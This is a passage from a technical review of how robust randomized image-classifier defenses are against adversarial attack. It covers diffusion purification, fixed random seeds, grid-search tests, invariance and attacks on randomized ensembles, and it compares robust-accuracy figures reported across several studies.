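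The noise has to be saved because recomputing a step with new noise would give the gradient for a path that the image never took. Du and colleagues compared checkpointed gradients with ordinary ones where both fitted in memory, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million. Checkpointing runs the network twice for every step, which roughly doubled the time per gradient in their measurements.

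The gradient is exact only for one random draw. It varies between draws, so the attacker also needs EOT, which multiplies the computation by the number of draws. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 20 draws each. With 100 reverse steps per draw, that is 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for one image.

Chen and colleagues had already attacked DiffPure with checkpointing in 2023 and measured 53.5% accuracy under the attack, but Li and colleagues consider that they used too few steps or draws. Du and colleagues also list *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) among the works that strengthened attacks on purification with better gradients or lower memory use.

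### DiffPure's score from 2022 to 2026

All evaluations below used CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 and DiffPure's usual amount of noise. "Small" means the classifier was WideResNet-28-10, and "large" means it was WideResNet-70-16. SDE is DiffPure's own sampler.

| Evaluation and gradient | Sampler | Classifier | Steps × draws | Images | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, adjoint | SDE | Small | AutoAttack | 512 | AutoAttack's own | 70.64% |
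| Lee and Kim, surrogate | SDE | Small | 200 × 20 | 512 | Mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate | SDE | Large | 200 × 20 | 512 | Mean of five runs | 51.13% |
| Liu and colleagues, exact | SDE | Small | 20 × 10 | 1,024 | One draw | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, exact | SDE | Small | 200 × 20 | 1,024 | One draw | 48.93% |
| Li and colleagues, exact | DDPM | Large | 200 × 20 | 512 | Mean of three runs | 45.83% |
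| Du and colleagues, exact | SDE | Small | 100 × 20 | 510 | Saved image, one draw | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues, exact | SDE | Small | 100 × 20 | 510 | Saved image, 50 draws | 41.76% |

Later papers cite two results for Lee and Kim, 46.84% and 51.13%. Both are correct, but the second is for a larger classifier. Li and colleagues compare their 45.83% with the second figure and apparently used the larger classifier too.

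The largest drop, from 70.64% to 46.84%, involved two changes, a new gradient and a new attack. Lee and Kim also tested the other combinations:

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.64% (original) | 74.38% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Neither change alone would have revealed the defense's weakness. PGD with the adjoint gradient did slightly worse than the original attack, and AutoAttack with the better gradient lowered accuracy by only seven points. Liu and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's poor performance to a bug in its version for randomized defenses. After they fixed the bug, AutoAttack gave similar results to PGD but took much longer.

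The number of gradients also mattered. Liu and colleagues first attacked DiffPure with only 200 exact gradients per image, which left it with 55.96% accuracy, nine points above Lee and Kim's result with 4,000 approximate gradients. When Liu and colleagues increased the number to 4,000, accuracy fell to 48.93%.

That is still no lower than the surrogate attack's 46.84%, so the table doesn't by itself show that exact gradients beat a 20-step surrogate. The two groups used different test images and separately trained classifiers, and with 512 images the sampling error alone is about ±4 points. Li and colleagues' five-point improvement on the larger classifier could also be due to chance if the two sets of images differed.

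Du and colleagues ran both the surrogate attack and their exact attack on 510 images. The surrogate attack left DiffPure with 50.4% accuracy on one draw, seven points more than the exact attack did. But DiffPure's accuracy on unaltered images was also lower in the surrogate test, at 80.0% compared with 88.8% in the exact test, which they attribute to the surrogate's shorter chain. If the shorter chain was also used for scoring, the surrogate attack faced a weaker defense, and the real gap may be larger.

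Li and colleagues checked whether their attack had leveled off. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs. As with the tuned transformation defense, this shows only that more draws or steps would not help the same attack. DiffHammer, a different attack, reached lower scores against DiffPure.

### MEFA's re-scored results

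MEFA computes gradients with checkpointing, then re-scores the adversarial examples using either one new draw or the averaged logits from 50 new draws. Du and colleagues' main experiment ran APGD, the version of PGD with adaptive step sizes included in AutoAttack, for 100 steps with 20 draws per step. They scored DiffAttack's examples the same way. In each cell, the first figure is for one draw and the second is for 50.

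| Purifier | No attack | MEFA | DiffAttack, re-scored | DiffAttack, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion (DiffPure) | 89.00% / 93.33% | 45.69% / 42.75% | 55.49% / 61.57% | 46.88% |
| Discrete diffusion (DDPM) | 85.69% / 92.94% | 40.20% / 35.29% | 64.70% / 67.65% | 54.69% |
| Energy-based model | 72.16% / 85.69% | 7.84% / 6.08% | – | – |

Averaging 50 draws raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered it under MEFA. Like voting, averaging mostly strengthens the most common answer for each image, so it helps the defense when the attack is weak. For example, it raised DiffPure's accuracy from 70.0% to 77.7% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5.

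The same effect accounts for part of the gap between DiffAttack's reported 46.88% and the re-scored 61.57%. The re-scored figure is 55.49% on a single draw, and averaging 50 draws in the defense adds the other six points. Du and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to recording a success at the first wrong answer during the attack. Chance may also have contributed. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test set as small as 64 images, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

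Re-scoring made the adjoint attack look even weaker. On 100 images, PGD with adjoint gradients left DiffPure with 88.3% accuracy on one draw, only 5 points below its 93.3% on unaltered images. DiffPure's original 70.64% may therefore contain two errors in opposite directions. The poor gradient made the score too high, and AutoAttack may have made it too low by stopping at the first misclassification.

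The adjoint attack was also the slowest, taking 23 minutes per image on the same hardware, compared with 18 for MEFA and about four for the surrogate attack. Scoring saved images is much faster than attacking again. For the energy-based defense, scoring took 27 seconds per image, while a standard evaluation took 13 minutes.

That defense shows how far an approximate gradient can mislead. An energy-based model assigns each image an energy U, which is low for realistic images, and the defense lowers it in 1,500 noisy steps:

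$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \eta z_k$$

The defense's designers had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues got 49.8% with a similar attack and 6.1% with exact gradients, but they had first retrained the model with a smooth activation function because exact gradients give the attacker no advantage over BPDA on the original. Each purification step already contains a gradient of U, so differentiating the step requires the second derivative of U. The original network is piecewise linear, so this second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the derivative of each step is the same as if the step did nothing. The exact gradient therefore equals the BPDA gradient. The 6.1% applies to the smooth version, and the original's higher score is a clear case of gradient masking rather than evidence that it removes attacks better.

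MEFA's main weakness is its small test sets, with only 510 images even on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, Du and colleagues used 100 images and reduced the robust accuracy of DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier to 22% (± 8 points). The DiffPure paper had reported 40.9%. The drop is substantial even with that margin of error, although the two evaluations used different images.

### Purifiers trained against attacks

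Later designers tried to make the diffusion model itself better at removing attacks. ADBM, from Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on attacked images so that the reverse process leads from a noisy attacked image back to the clean one. They compared it with DiffPure, using five DDIM steps for both defenses and an exact-gradient attack with 200 steps and 20 draws. ADBM scored 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%, with standard deviations of about two points each, so the improvement is modest but probably real. ADBM also scored 5.3 points higher under ℓ1 attacks and 2.5 points higher under ℓ2 attacks.

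Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DiffPure in a similar way and raised its accuracy under their stronger attack from 48.9% to 55.8%. On ImageNet, the same method raised accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.8%. They suggest that larger models and more data may be necessary there.

Lee and Kim kept the diffusion model but changed the schedule. Their defense purifies the image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and averages ten such runs. It scored 55.8% with the smaller classifier, nine points above DiffPure. But each of the ten runs takes 470 reverse steps, and the strongest of the six attacks they tried computed its gradient through only seven steps. In their tests on DiffPure, attacking with a four-step surrogate left accuracy 16 points higher than attacking with a 20-step one. An exact attack would therefore probably lower the 55.8%.

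GDMP's results are harder to reconcile. Its guidance steers the purified image toward the submitted one, which preserves the content but also risks preserving the attack. Lee and Kim found that this guidance lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 24.1%, or to 6.9% with another measure of similarity. Under Liu and colleagues' weaker attack, with 20 steps and ten draws, all three versions had robust accuracy between 38% and 41%. From these results alone, an evaluator would have concluded that guidance makes no difference.

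Adversarial training still gives higher robust accuracy against the kind of attack used in training. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best adversarially trained network kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget, 23 points more than ADBM. Under ℓ1 attacks (budget 12) and ℓ2 attacks (budget 1), which neither defense had trained on, the network fell to 8.5% and 29.0%, while ADBM kept 49.6% and 63.3%. These figures favor purification against unexpected attacks, but AutoAttack is well tested on deterministic networks, while a better attack on the purifier may still appear. In Lee and Kim's tests, adding purification to an adversarially trained network lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

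Purification was much more robust against attackers without gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the defended model. DiffPure kept at least 92% accuracy under each attack, while the best adversarially trained network kept between 67% and 80%. Random noise disrupts the search in such attacks, so the result is little evidence of robustness against white-box attackers.

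A long reverse process also seems to add little robustness once the gradients are exact. When Li and colleagues cut the DDIM sampler from 100 steps to one, robust accuracy went from 41.2% to 41.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. A defender can therefore use a few DDIM steps instead of 100, which lets an evaluator compute exact gradients with ordinary backpropagation. Li and colleagues report that at five steps their attack takes about as much compute as AutoAttack.

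## What remains when the randomness is fixed

An exact gradient through a purifier is exact for only one random draw. An evaluator can avoid this limitation by fixing every random number, so that the attack and the final prediction use the same draw. The defense is then a deterministic classifier, and PGD can attack it without EOT. The gap between robust accuracy with fresh draws and with fixed draws indicates how much of the score depends on the attacker not knowing the draw. For diffusion purification, published estimates of that share range from about a quarter to about two thirds.

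### Fixing the draws

The evaluator first has to find every source of randomness. Most diffusion purifiers add noise at the start and again at each reverse step, so fixing only the initial noise leaves the defense random. To catch mistakes, the evaluator can check that the same image gives identical scores twice in a row and that fixing the randomness hardly changes accuracy on unaltered images. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei measured 86.0% accuracy on unaltered images with fresh random draws and 85.8% with fixed ones.

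Researchers set the seed in different ways. Lucas and colleagues reset the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction, so all test images share one draw, and an unusual draw could shift the whole result. Liu and Wei compute each seed from a base seed, the image's position in the test set and the step number, so each image has its own draw, which stays the same during the attack and the test.

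The meaning of the resulting score depends on the deployed system. If a service runs with a fixed seed, the score is its robust accuracy against an attacker who has learned that seed. If the service draws new random numbers each time but they leak in advance, the score describes the damage from the leak. If the draws are fresh and secret, fixing them is only a diagnostic, because the service's true robust accuracy is at least as high as with known draws.

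### Retries against a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in deployment where possible, partly because a deterministic classifier stops the persistent attacker, who resubmits one image until a random draw causes a misclassification. To test this on randomized smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results into groups of n and took a majority vote in each group. With n = 100, this gives 1,000 predictions per image, from which they estimated the probability p of a correct prediction and the repeated-try accuracy. The fixed-seed version used the same n noise patterns every time, so it needed only one prediction per image.

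As the number of tries grew, the randomized version's accuracy fell below that of the fixed-seed version, which stayed constant. This happened at every number of copies n tested, including the 100 used by Cohen and colleagues. The paper describes no adversarial perturbation in this experiment, so the drop apparently comes from unaltered images that get a wrong label if someone submits them often enough.

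Voting limits this problem to borderline images. Suppose there are two possible labels and each prediction is the majority vote over 101 noisy copies of an image. If each copy has a 70% chance of getting the right label, the prediction is almost always correct. If that chance is 55%, a single prediction is correct 84% of the time, but ten predictions in a row are all correct only 18% of the time.

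Lucas and colleagues also state the result as an inequality. Let q be the probability that the fixed-seed classifier labels an image correctly. They write that p^N ≤ q is guaranteed, and that the inequality is strict whenever p is below 1. This can't hold for every image, because with a fixed seed q is either 0 or 1. Take an image with p = 0.9 and a seed that happens to give the wrong label. Then q is 0, while p^10 is 0.35. The inequality does hold on average over seeds d, because a randomly chosen seed gives the right label with probability p:

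$$\mathbb{E}_d\left[q_d(x)\right] = p(x) \ge p(x)^N$$

With many test images, a single seed usually comes close to this average. If p is 0.9 for every attacked image, a fixed seed keeps accuracy at about 90% however often the attacker resubmits the images. With fresh draws, accuracy falls to 34.9% over ten tries. But under the fixed seed, the other 10% of images get the wrong label every time, including when someone else submits a copy.

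An attacker might also regain the benefit of retries by changing the image slightly each time, depending on how the defense uses its seed. If a service computes the seed from the pixel values so that exact duplicates always get the same answer, changing one pixel value by one level produces a new draw, and retries work as well as before. If a fixed seed always selects the same crop, shifting the picture by a few pixels has the same effect as choosing a different crop. Such a shift usually exceeds the perturbation budget, but a user trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter does not need to stay within it.

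Small random edits probably achieve much less against a diffusion purifier that always adds the same noise. Liu and Wei found that when they kept the image and varied the noise, the purified images lay an average ℓ2 distance of 3.28 from their center. When they fixed the noise and varied the image at random within the attack budget, the distance was 0.24. The noise produced about 170 times as much variance as the changes to the image. With fixed noise, slightly edited copies would therefore mostly get the same label.

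A directed search is more promising for the attacker because a fixed-seed classifier gives consistent answers, without the noise that disrupts black-box attacks on a randomized defense. Lucas and colleagues suggest trying black-box attacks on fixed-seed versions, and comparing attackers who know the seed with attackers who don't, but leave both to future work. So far, fixing the seed has been shown to work only against exact resubmission.

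### Three defenses with a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against white-box attackers. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 against random and fixed-seed versions of three defenses, using each defense's published code.

For randomized smoothing, the versions with random and fixed noise scored the same once the classifier used about five noisy copies of the input. The paper concludes that the robustness comes from combining predictions at many nearby points, which a fixed set of noise patterns does equally well. A vote over 100 copies is almost deterministic, so knowing which 100 noise patterns the classifier will use helps an attacker little.

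The energy-based defense they tested adds random noise only once, before it starts to refine the image. They ran one, two or five of these processes in parallel for each prediction and compared the two versions at four perturbation sizes. The scores were nearly identical, even with a single process, where there is nothing to average. These scores don't show whether the initial noise hardly affected the outcome or the attack was too weak to exploit a known draw.

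For DiffPure they also tested intermediate versions that cycled through k seeds, so that consecutive predictions used different noise.

| Seeds in the cycle | DiffPure's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 | 88% |
| Fresh draw each time | 88% |

The fixed-seed version of DiffPure kept 76% of the original's robust accuracy (67 out of 88). Lucas and colleagues take this to mean that most of its robustness comes from the denoising, which would protect the classifier without any randomness.

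### Exhaustive search in a few dimensions

A deterministic defense also allows a test that needs no gradients, which Lucas and colleagues call subspace grid-sweep. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, too many to try every change within the budget, but an evaluator can search a low-dimensional subspace almost completely. The evaluator picks K perpendicular directions, with K between 1 and 6, and tests only combinations of them. Dividing each direction into B positions gives a grid of up to B^K points. Lucas and colleagues used 1,001 positions in one dimension and nine per direction in six dimensions, which gives up to 531,441 points per image in the six-dimensional case.

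They then ran a random search with the same number of points, and PGD restricted to the same slice. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the defense is probably masking its gradients.

The test used k-winners-take-all, the deterministic defense with sudden jumps in its output, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the methods found an adversarial example for it. The table gives the share of these vulnerable images that each method found.

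| Search method | Undefended network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

On the undefended network, PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image. On k-winners-take-all, it missed 14% of vulnerable images with ten starts and 9% with 20. The gap between PGD and the grid was widest in six dimensions, where the grid found all the vulnerable images and PGD with 20 starts found 83%. The defended network still had adversarial examples, but following its gradients no longer found them reliably.

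These percentages do not measure robustness, because they do not reflect how many images were vulnerable in the first place. A grid with no adversarial examples also proves little, since at least 3,066 other dimensions remain unsearched. The method needs fixed random draws, because otherwise a randomized defense would probably misclassify some point on so large a grid by chance.

### When the attacker knows the noise

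Liu and colleagues' results were much less favorable to purification. They put the DDPM sampler into DiffPure's framework and revealed different parts of the random draw to the attacker. The attacks used exact gradients and the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise | 45.41% |
| Noise in the reverse steps | 35.25% |
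| All of it | 16.80% |

Accuracy fell by two points when the attacker knew only the initial noise, by 12 points when the attacker knew only the reverse noise, and by 30 points when the attacker knew both. Either source of noise, when unknown, was enough to hide much of the best attack direction. With DDIM, which adds no noise during the reverse process, the defense lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise.

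Later papers quote the 16.8% as a result for diffusion purification in general. It was measured on this DDPM version, so it should be compared with 47.27%, not with scores for DiffPure's own sampler. The same classifier scored 0% without purification, so purification helped even when the attacker knew the random draws.

Liu and Wei make the comparison into a formula:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \underbrace{\text{robust accuracy with fixed draws}}_{\text{genuine robustness}} + \text{randomness residual}$$

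The residual is the accuracy with fresh draws minus the accuracy with fixed draws. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the DDPM purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD with one draw per step, 59.3% under PGD with EOT and 23.7% with fixed draws. The residual was 48 percentage points for plain PGD and 36 with EOT. On 200 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255, BPDA was the only feasible attack. It left 63.7% accuracy with fresh draws, 59.0% with EOT added and 29.5% with fixed draws.

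The residual depends on the attack as well as on the defense. The 59.3% is 12 points higher than Liu and colleagues measured for a similar purifier, although the attack computed three times as many gradients. This is probably because its steps were small, each a thirtieth of the budget. Over 40 steps, a pixel value could move at most 1.3 times the budget, if every step went the same way. If the noisy gradient has the right sign 60% of the time, the value moves only about a quarter of the budget on average. Liu and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the budget. With a stronger attack of 200 steps and 20 draws, they lowered the accuracy of their DDPM version from 47.27% to 41.02%, so its lead over the 16.80% figure shrank from 30 points to 24.

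### What purification does with a known draw

One would expect a purifier to move an attacked image back toward the original. Liu and Wei found the opposite. DDPM purification increased the average ℓ2 distance from the original image from 1.08 to 3.64, because the random noise changes the image far more than the attack does. With fixed noise, however, the original and the attacked image undergo almost the same change and end up close together. The authors measure this with a compression rate,

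$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|g(x+\eta; r) - g(x; r)\|}{\|\eta\|},$$

where g(x; r) is the purified image under draw r and η is a small random change. For DDPM the rate was 0.23, so a change reached the classifier at less than a quarter of its original size. An undefended network can withstand such small changes on some images. By measuring how large a change it took to fool the classifier on purified images, Liu and Wei could predict robust accuracy from the compression rate alone.

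| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy, fixed draws | Measured accuracy, fixed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse steps only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The ranking is right, but two of the predictions are too high. The compression rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier shrinks less.

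The same paper explains the residual geometrically. Each fixed draw has a best attack direction, and an attack succeeds if it goes far enough along it. Attacks computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and an attack built for one draw left 77.4% accuracy on another. EOT raised the correlation with the best direction to 0.17. If every pair of draws had a correlation of 0.08, averaging over unlimited draws would give a direction whose correlation with each draw's direction is √0.08, or about 0.28. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that EOT with 15 draws could still improve. Liu and Wei also expect more draws to lower the score, though they have no measurements for correlations between 0.2 and 1.

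### Why the DiffPure results disagree

With a fixed seed, DiffPure kept three quarters of its robust accuracy in one study, while similar purifiers kept 36% to 40% of theirs in the two studies that used exact gradients and EOT. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the attack used by Lucas and colleagues, which left DiffPure with 88% accuracy. DiffPure labels about 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the attack had almost no effect. They used DiffPure's published code, which presumably computed gradients with the adjoint method. Du and colleagues got nearly the same score, 88.3%, when they re-scored images from a PGD attack with adjoint gradients.

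Fixing the seed doesn't correct a bad gradient. The 67% for the fixed-seed version is close to the 70.5% that Lee and Kim measured with adjoint gradients when they made DiffPure's reverse process deterministic. Both are far above the 16.8% and 23.7% measured with exact gradients and known draws.

A weak attack also makes randomness look unimportant. In the extreme case, an attack that does nothing gives the same score with fresh and fixed draws. The results for several seeds suggest that the attack used here was weak. Fooling three known noise patterns should be much easier than fooling an unlimited number, yet the attack did no better against three.

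There is also some doubt about how much of the noise was fixed. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but DiffPure's sampler also adds noise at every reverse step. If that noise stayed random, the 67% applies to an attacker who knew only part of the noise. The 21-point drop makes this less likely, since knowing the initial noise alone produced a drop of only two points in Liu and colleagues' tests.

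The smoothing results are consistent with these findings because smoothing combines many draws, while DiffPure uses one. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss around an image can rise steeply for a single draw even when the average over draws is smooth. An attacker who knows the draw can exploit this steepness in DiffPure, but smoothing's vote over many draws largely removes it.

### Robustness and invariance

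Gao and colleagues describe another way a randomized defense can lose its robustness, without any leak. They call a classifier invariant to a defense if the random transformation never changes the label it assigns. Designers retrain the classifier on transformed images to make it invariant, because the transformation would otherwise cause mistakes on ordinary images. But if the classifier becomes completely invariant, it gives the same answers with or without the defense and is equally easy to attack either way.

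In their example, the input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classes are equally common. The best classifier uses the sign of x and is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. An attacker who can shift x by ε = 0.5 toward the other class reduces this to Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, so 82.2% of the inputs that were classified correctly before the attack stay correct.

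The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. The sum has a mean of 2 or 0 and a variance of 1 + σ² = 2. If the classifier still goes by the sign, its accuracy under attack is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{-\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right] = \frac{85.6\% + 36.2\%}{2} = 60.9\%.$$

Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to 1, halfway between the new means, and raises accuracy under attack to Φ((1 − ε)/√2), or 63.8%. If the defense then takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise cancels out and the classifier again classifies by the sign of x.

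| Classifier | No attack | Under attack | Initially correct inputs that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defended, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defended and retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with many votes | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the last column, where the defense helps at first but loses its benefit as the classifier becomes more invariant. They prove that, in their setting, the robustness from the defense strictly decreases whenever retraining or voting increases invariance. They also saw robustness fall on real images after they fine-tuned classifiers on transformed data.

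The defense never helps, though, when all inputs are counted. Without a vote, it leaves fewer correct answers under attack than no defense. The last column goes up because it excludes the many inputs that the defense gets wrong before the attack begins. Without retraining, these include half the inputs from the class with mean −1. Papers that attack only initially correct images can give the same false impression if they don't report accuracy on unaltered images alongside the robust score.

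A test with known draws would not have revealed this defense's weakness. The attacker's best move is to shift x toward the other class whatever θ is, so knowing θ doesn't help and the residual is zero. Liu and Wei's formula counts all of the defense's robustness as genuine, even though the undefended classifier is better. The comparison with fixed draws therefore needs the undefended classifier as a third entry.

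The theorem has a narrow scope. In the example, voting exactly restores the undefended classifier because there is only one threshold and the noise is symmetric around it. In a real network, a vote over noisy copies can produce a different and more robust classifier, as the certificates for randomized smoothing prove.

### Real protection or a weak attack

Researchers disagree about what to call the robustness that disappears when the attacker knows the random draws. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking and use "bona fide" only for the robustness that remains. Liu and colleagues accept it as a second kind of robustness and suggest strengthening it by making the attack's gradients vary more between draws.

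Part of the dispute comes from treating the residual as one quantity. Let K be the true robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the draws, U the true robust accuracy against one who doesn't, and M the accuracy that an evaluator measured without revealing the draws. Apart from sampling error, K ≤ U ≤ M, and the residual has two parts:

$$M - K = (M - U) + (U - K)$$

M − U is the result of a weak attack. U − K is real protection, as long as the draws stay secret and the attacker gets only one submission. Suppose a defense picks with equal probability between two networks, each of which can be fooled, but never both by the same change. Then K is 0% and U is 50%, because even the best attack fails half the time when the attacker doesn't know the draw. Random resizing and padding scored 32.8% in its original evaluation, but EOT reduced this to zero without using the coming draws, so all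 32.8 points came from a weak attack.

For diffusion purification, nobody knows U. The best evidence that much of the residual is real is that large attacks stopped improving. Li and colleagues doubled the steps or the draws and gained nothing. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the 128 patterns from which the noise will be chosen. They averaged the gradients over all 128, took a single step in that direction and found that the loss rose much less than in an attack on one known pattern. Their test shows only that the average gradient is a poor direction, although they conclude that randomness can help even against an attacker who knows every option. Wang and colleagues designed DiffHammer for cases where the average gradient is a poor direction, and it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by ten points more than PGD and EOT did.

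Past results for these defenses support the skeptics. The score of Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned transformation defense fell from 70.8% to 6.3% under an attacker who never saw the draws. A designer who reports a large residual asks readers to trust that no similar attack exists for the new defense. The score measured with known draws is not a safe lower limit either. The 16.8% came from an attack with only 20 steps, and a stronger attack might reduce it.

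Even the real part of the residual shrinks when the attacker can resubmit an input. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure lost about 20 points over ten draws.

Known-draw scores can still help designers see what they have improved. Liu and colleagues raised DiffPure's accuracy under their 20-step attack from 56.0% to 59.8% by adding more noise to the reverse process, but this lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 85.3%. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 62.1% without that loss. The fine-tuned purifiers also did better than the originals in tests with known noise, so the training had made them better at removing attacks. Liu and colleagues added the extra noise to make the attacker's gradients less reliable, and that benefit could disappear if the seed leaked or the attack improved.

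## Randomized ensembles and attacks on their members

A randomized ensemble picks one of a few networks at random to classify each input. An evaluator can therefore try every network and compute the ensemble's exact average accuracy on an attacked image, whereas a diffusion purifier has far too many possible random draws to try them all. Even so, evaluation with a standard attack overstated the robustness of one randomized ensemble by 20 percentage points.

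### One network per prediction

A randomized ensemble consists of M networks and a fixed probability α_i for each. For every input, the defense picks network i with probability α_i, regardless of what the input is, and returns that network's label. Its average accuracy on an image x with label y and change δ is

$$A(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta) = y\right],$$

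where the indicator 1[·] is 1 if network i is right and 0 if it is wrong. With three equally likely networks, the result can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

A deterministic ensemble averages the scores of all M networks and returns the class with the highest average, so each prediction takes M times as much computation as in a randomized ensemble, which runs only one network. To fool the deterministic ensemble, an attacker has to change the averaged scores enough to change the label, whereas fooling any one member of a randomized ensemble lowers its average accuracy by the probability of selecting that member.

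### When the average gradient misleads

The obvious attack is PGD on the average loss of the members, weighted by their probabilities. This is EOT without sampling error, because the attacker can add up all M gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call it adaptive PGD and prove that it can fail even against linear classifiers. (They shorten the name to APGD, but it is not the PGD with adaptive step sizes used in MEFA.)

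In the simplest form of the example, the input is a single number, and the ensemble chooses with equal probability between two classifiers, f₁(x) = 1 + x and f₂(x) = 1 − x. A classifier is correct when its output is positive, so both are correct at the original input, x = 0. The attacker may change x by up to 2. Moving to x = 2 makes f₂ wrong, and moving to x = −2 makes f₁ wrong. Either move would halve average accuracy. But at x = 0 the two loss gradients are equal and opposite, so their average is zero and PGD leaves x at 0.

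A random starting point solves this problem, since the gradients no longer cancel exactly and PGD moves to one end of the range. It doesn't help if the two classifiers have perpendicular gradients. Suppose the input has two values, x₁ and x₂, the classifiers are f₁ = 1 − x₁ and f₂ = 1 − x₂, and the attacker can move the input up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.2 from (0, 0).

| Change | f₁ | f₂ | Average cross-entropy loss | Average accuracy |
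|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 50% |
| (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |

PGD tends to end at the change that fools neither classifier because that change has the higher loss, and more steps or restarts only make this more likely. This is a small version of the gradient dilemma that DiffHammer was designed to avoid.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), targets one network at a time and judges each change by average accuracy instead of loss. It works as follows:

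1. Sort the networks by probability, with the most likely first, and start from the unaltered image.
2. For the first network, estimate the distance to the boundary with each other class. If F_m is the logit of the class that the network currently assigns and F_j that of another class, the estimate is

$$\zeta_j = \frac{|F_m - F_j|}{\|\nabla F_m - \nabla F_j\|_q}.$$

   For an ℓ∞ budget, the norm in the denominator is the sum of absolute values, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the Euclidean length. The smallest ζ_j gives the nearest boundary, its distance ζ, and the direction g that reaches it fastest.
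3. Combine g with the change δ′ already found in this round, and rescale the result to the step size η:

$$\hat{\delta} = \eta\,\frac{\delta' + \beta g}{\|\delta' + \beta g\|}$$

If the boundary is closer than η, ARC makes the weight β large enough that the new change would certainly fool this network if it were linear. ARC then brings the image back within the perturbation budget, computes the average accuracy of the whole ensemble, and keeps the new change unless accuracy has gone up. It does the same for each remaining network, then starts another round from the resulting image.

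In the example with perpendicular gradients, ARC first tries (1.2, 0), which fools f₁. It then finds a change that fools f₂ but not f₁. Either change leaves average accuracy at 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds a permitted change that fools at least one member of the ensemble whenever such a change exists, provided that the members are two-class linear classifiers and all of them classify the original image correctly. ARC may not find the change that fools the most members, and the proof does not cover deep networks.

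### Boosted adversarial training under ARC

Their main target was boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues introduced in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). BAT trains one network adversarially, creates adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network on those examples. Pinot and colleagues' ensemble used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. They reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

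Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defense with several architectures. For two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, they measured:

| Attack | Adversarially trained network alone | BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (adaptive PGD for the ensemble) | 45.66% | 61.10% |
| ARC | 42.36% | 40.71% |

Under PGD, the ensemble appeared to be 15 points more robust than the single network, but under ARC it was less robust by under two points. The paper's headline comparison is between 40.71% for the ensemble and 45.66% for the single network, a five-point loss, but those figures come from different attacks. Even with the smaller loss, adding the second network did not help, since the ensemble was most robust when it never used that network.

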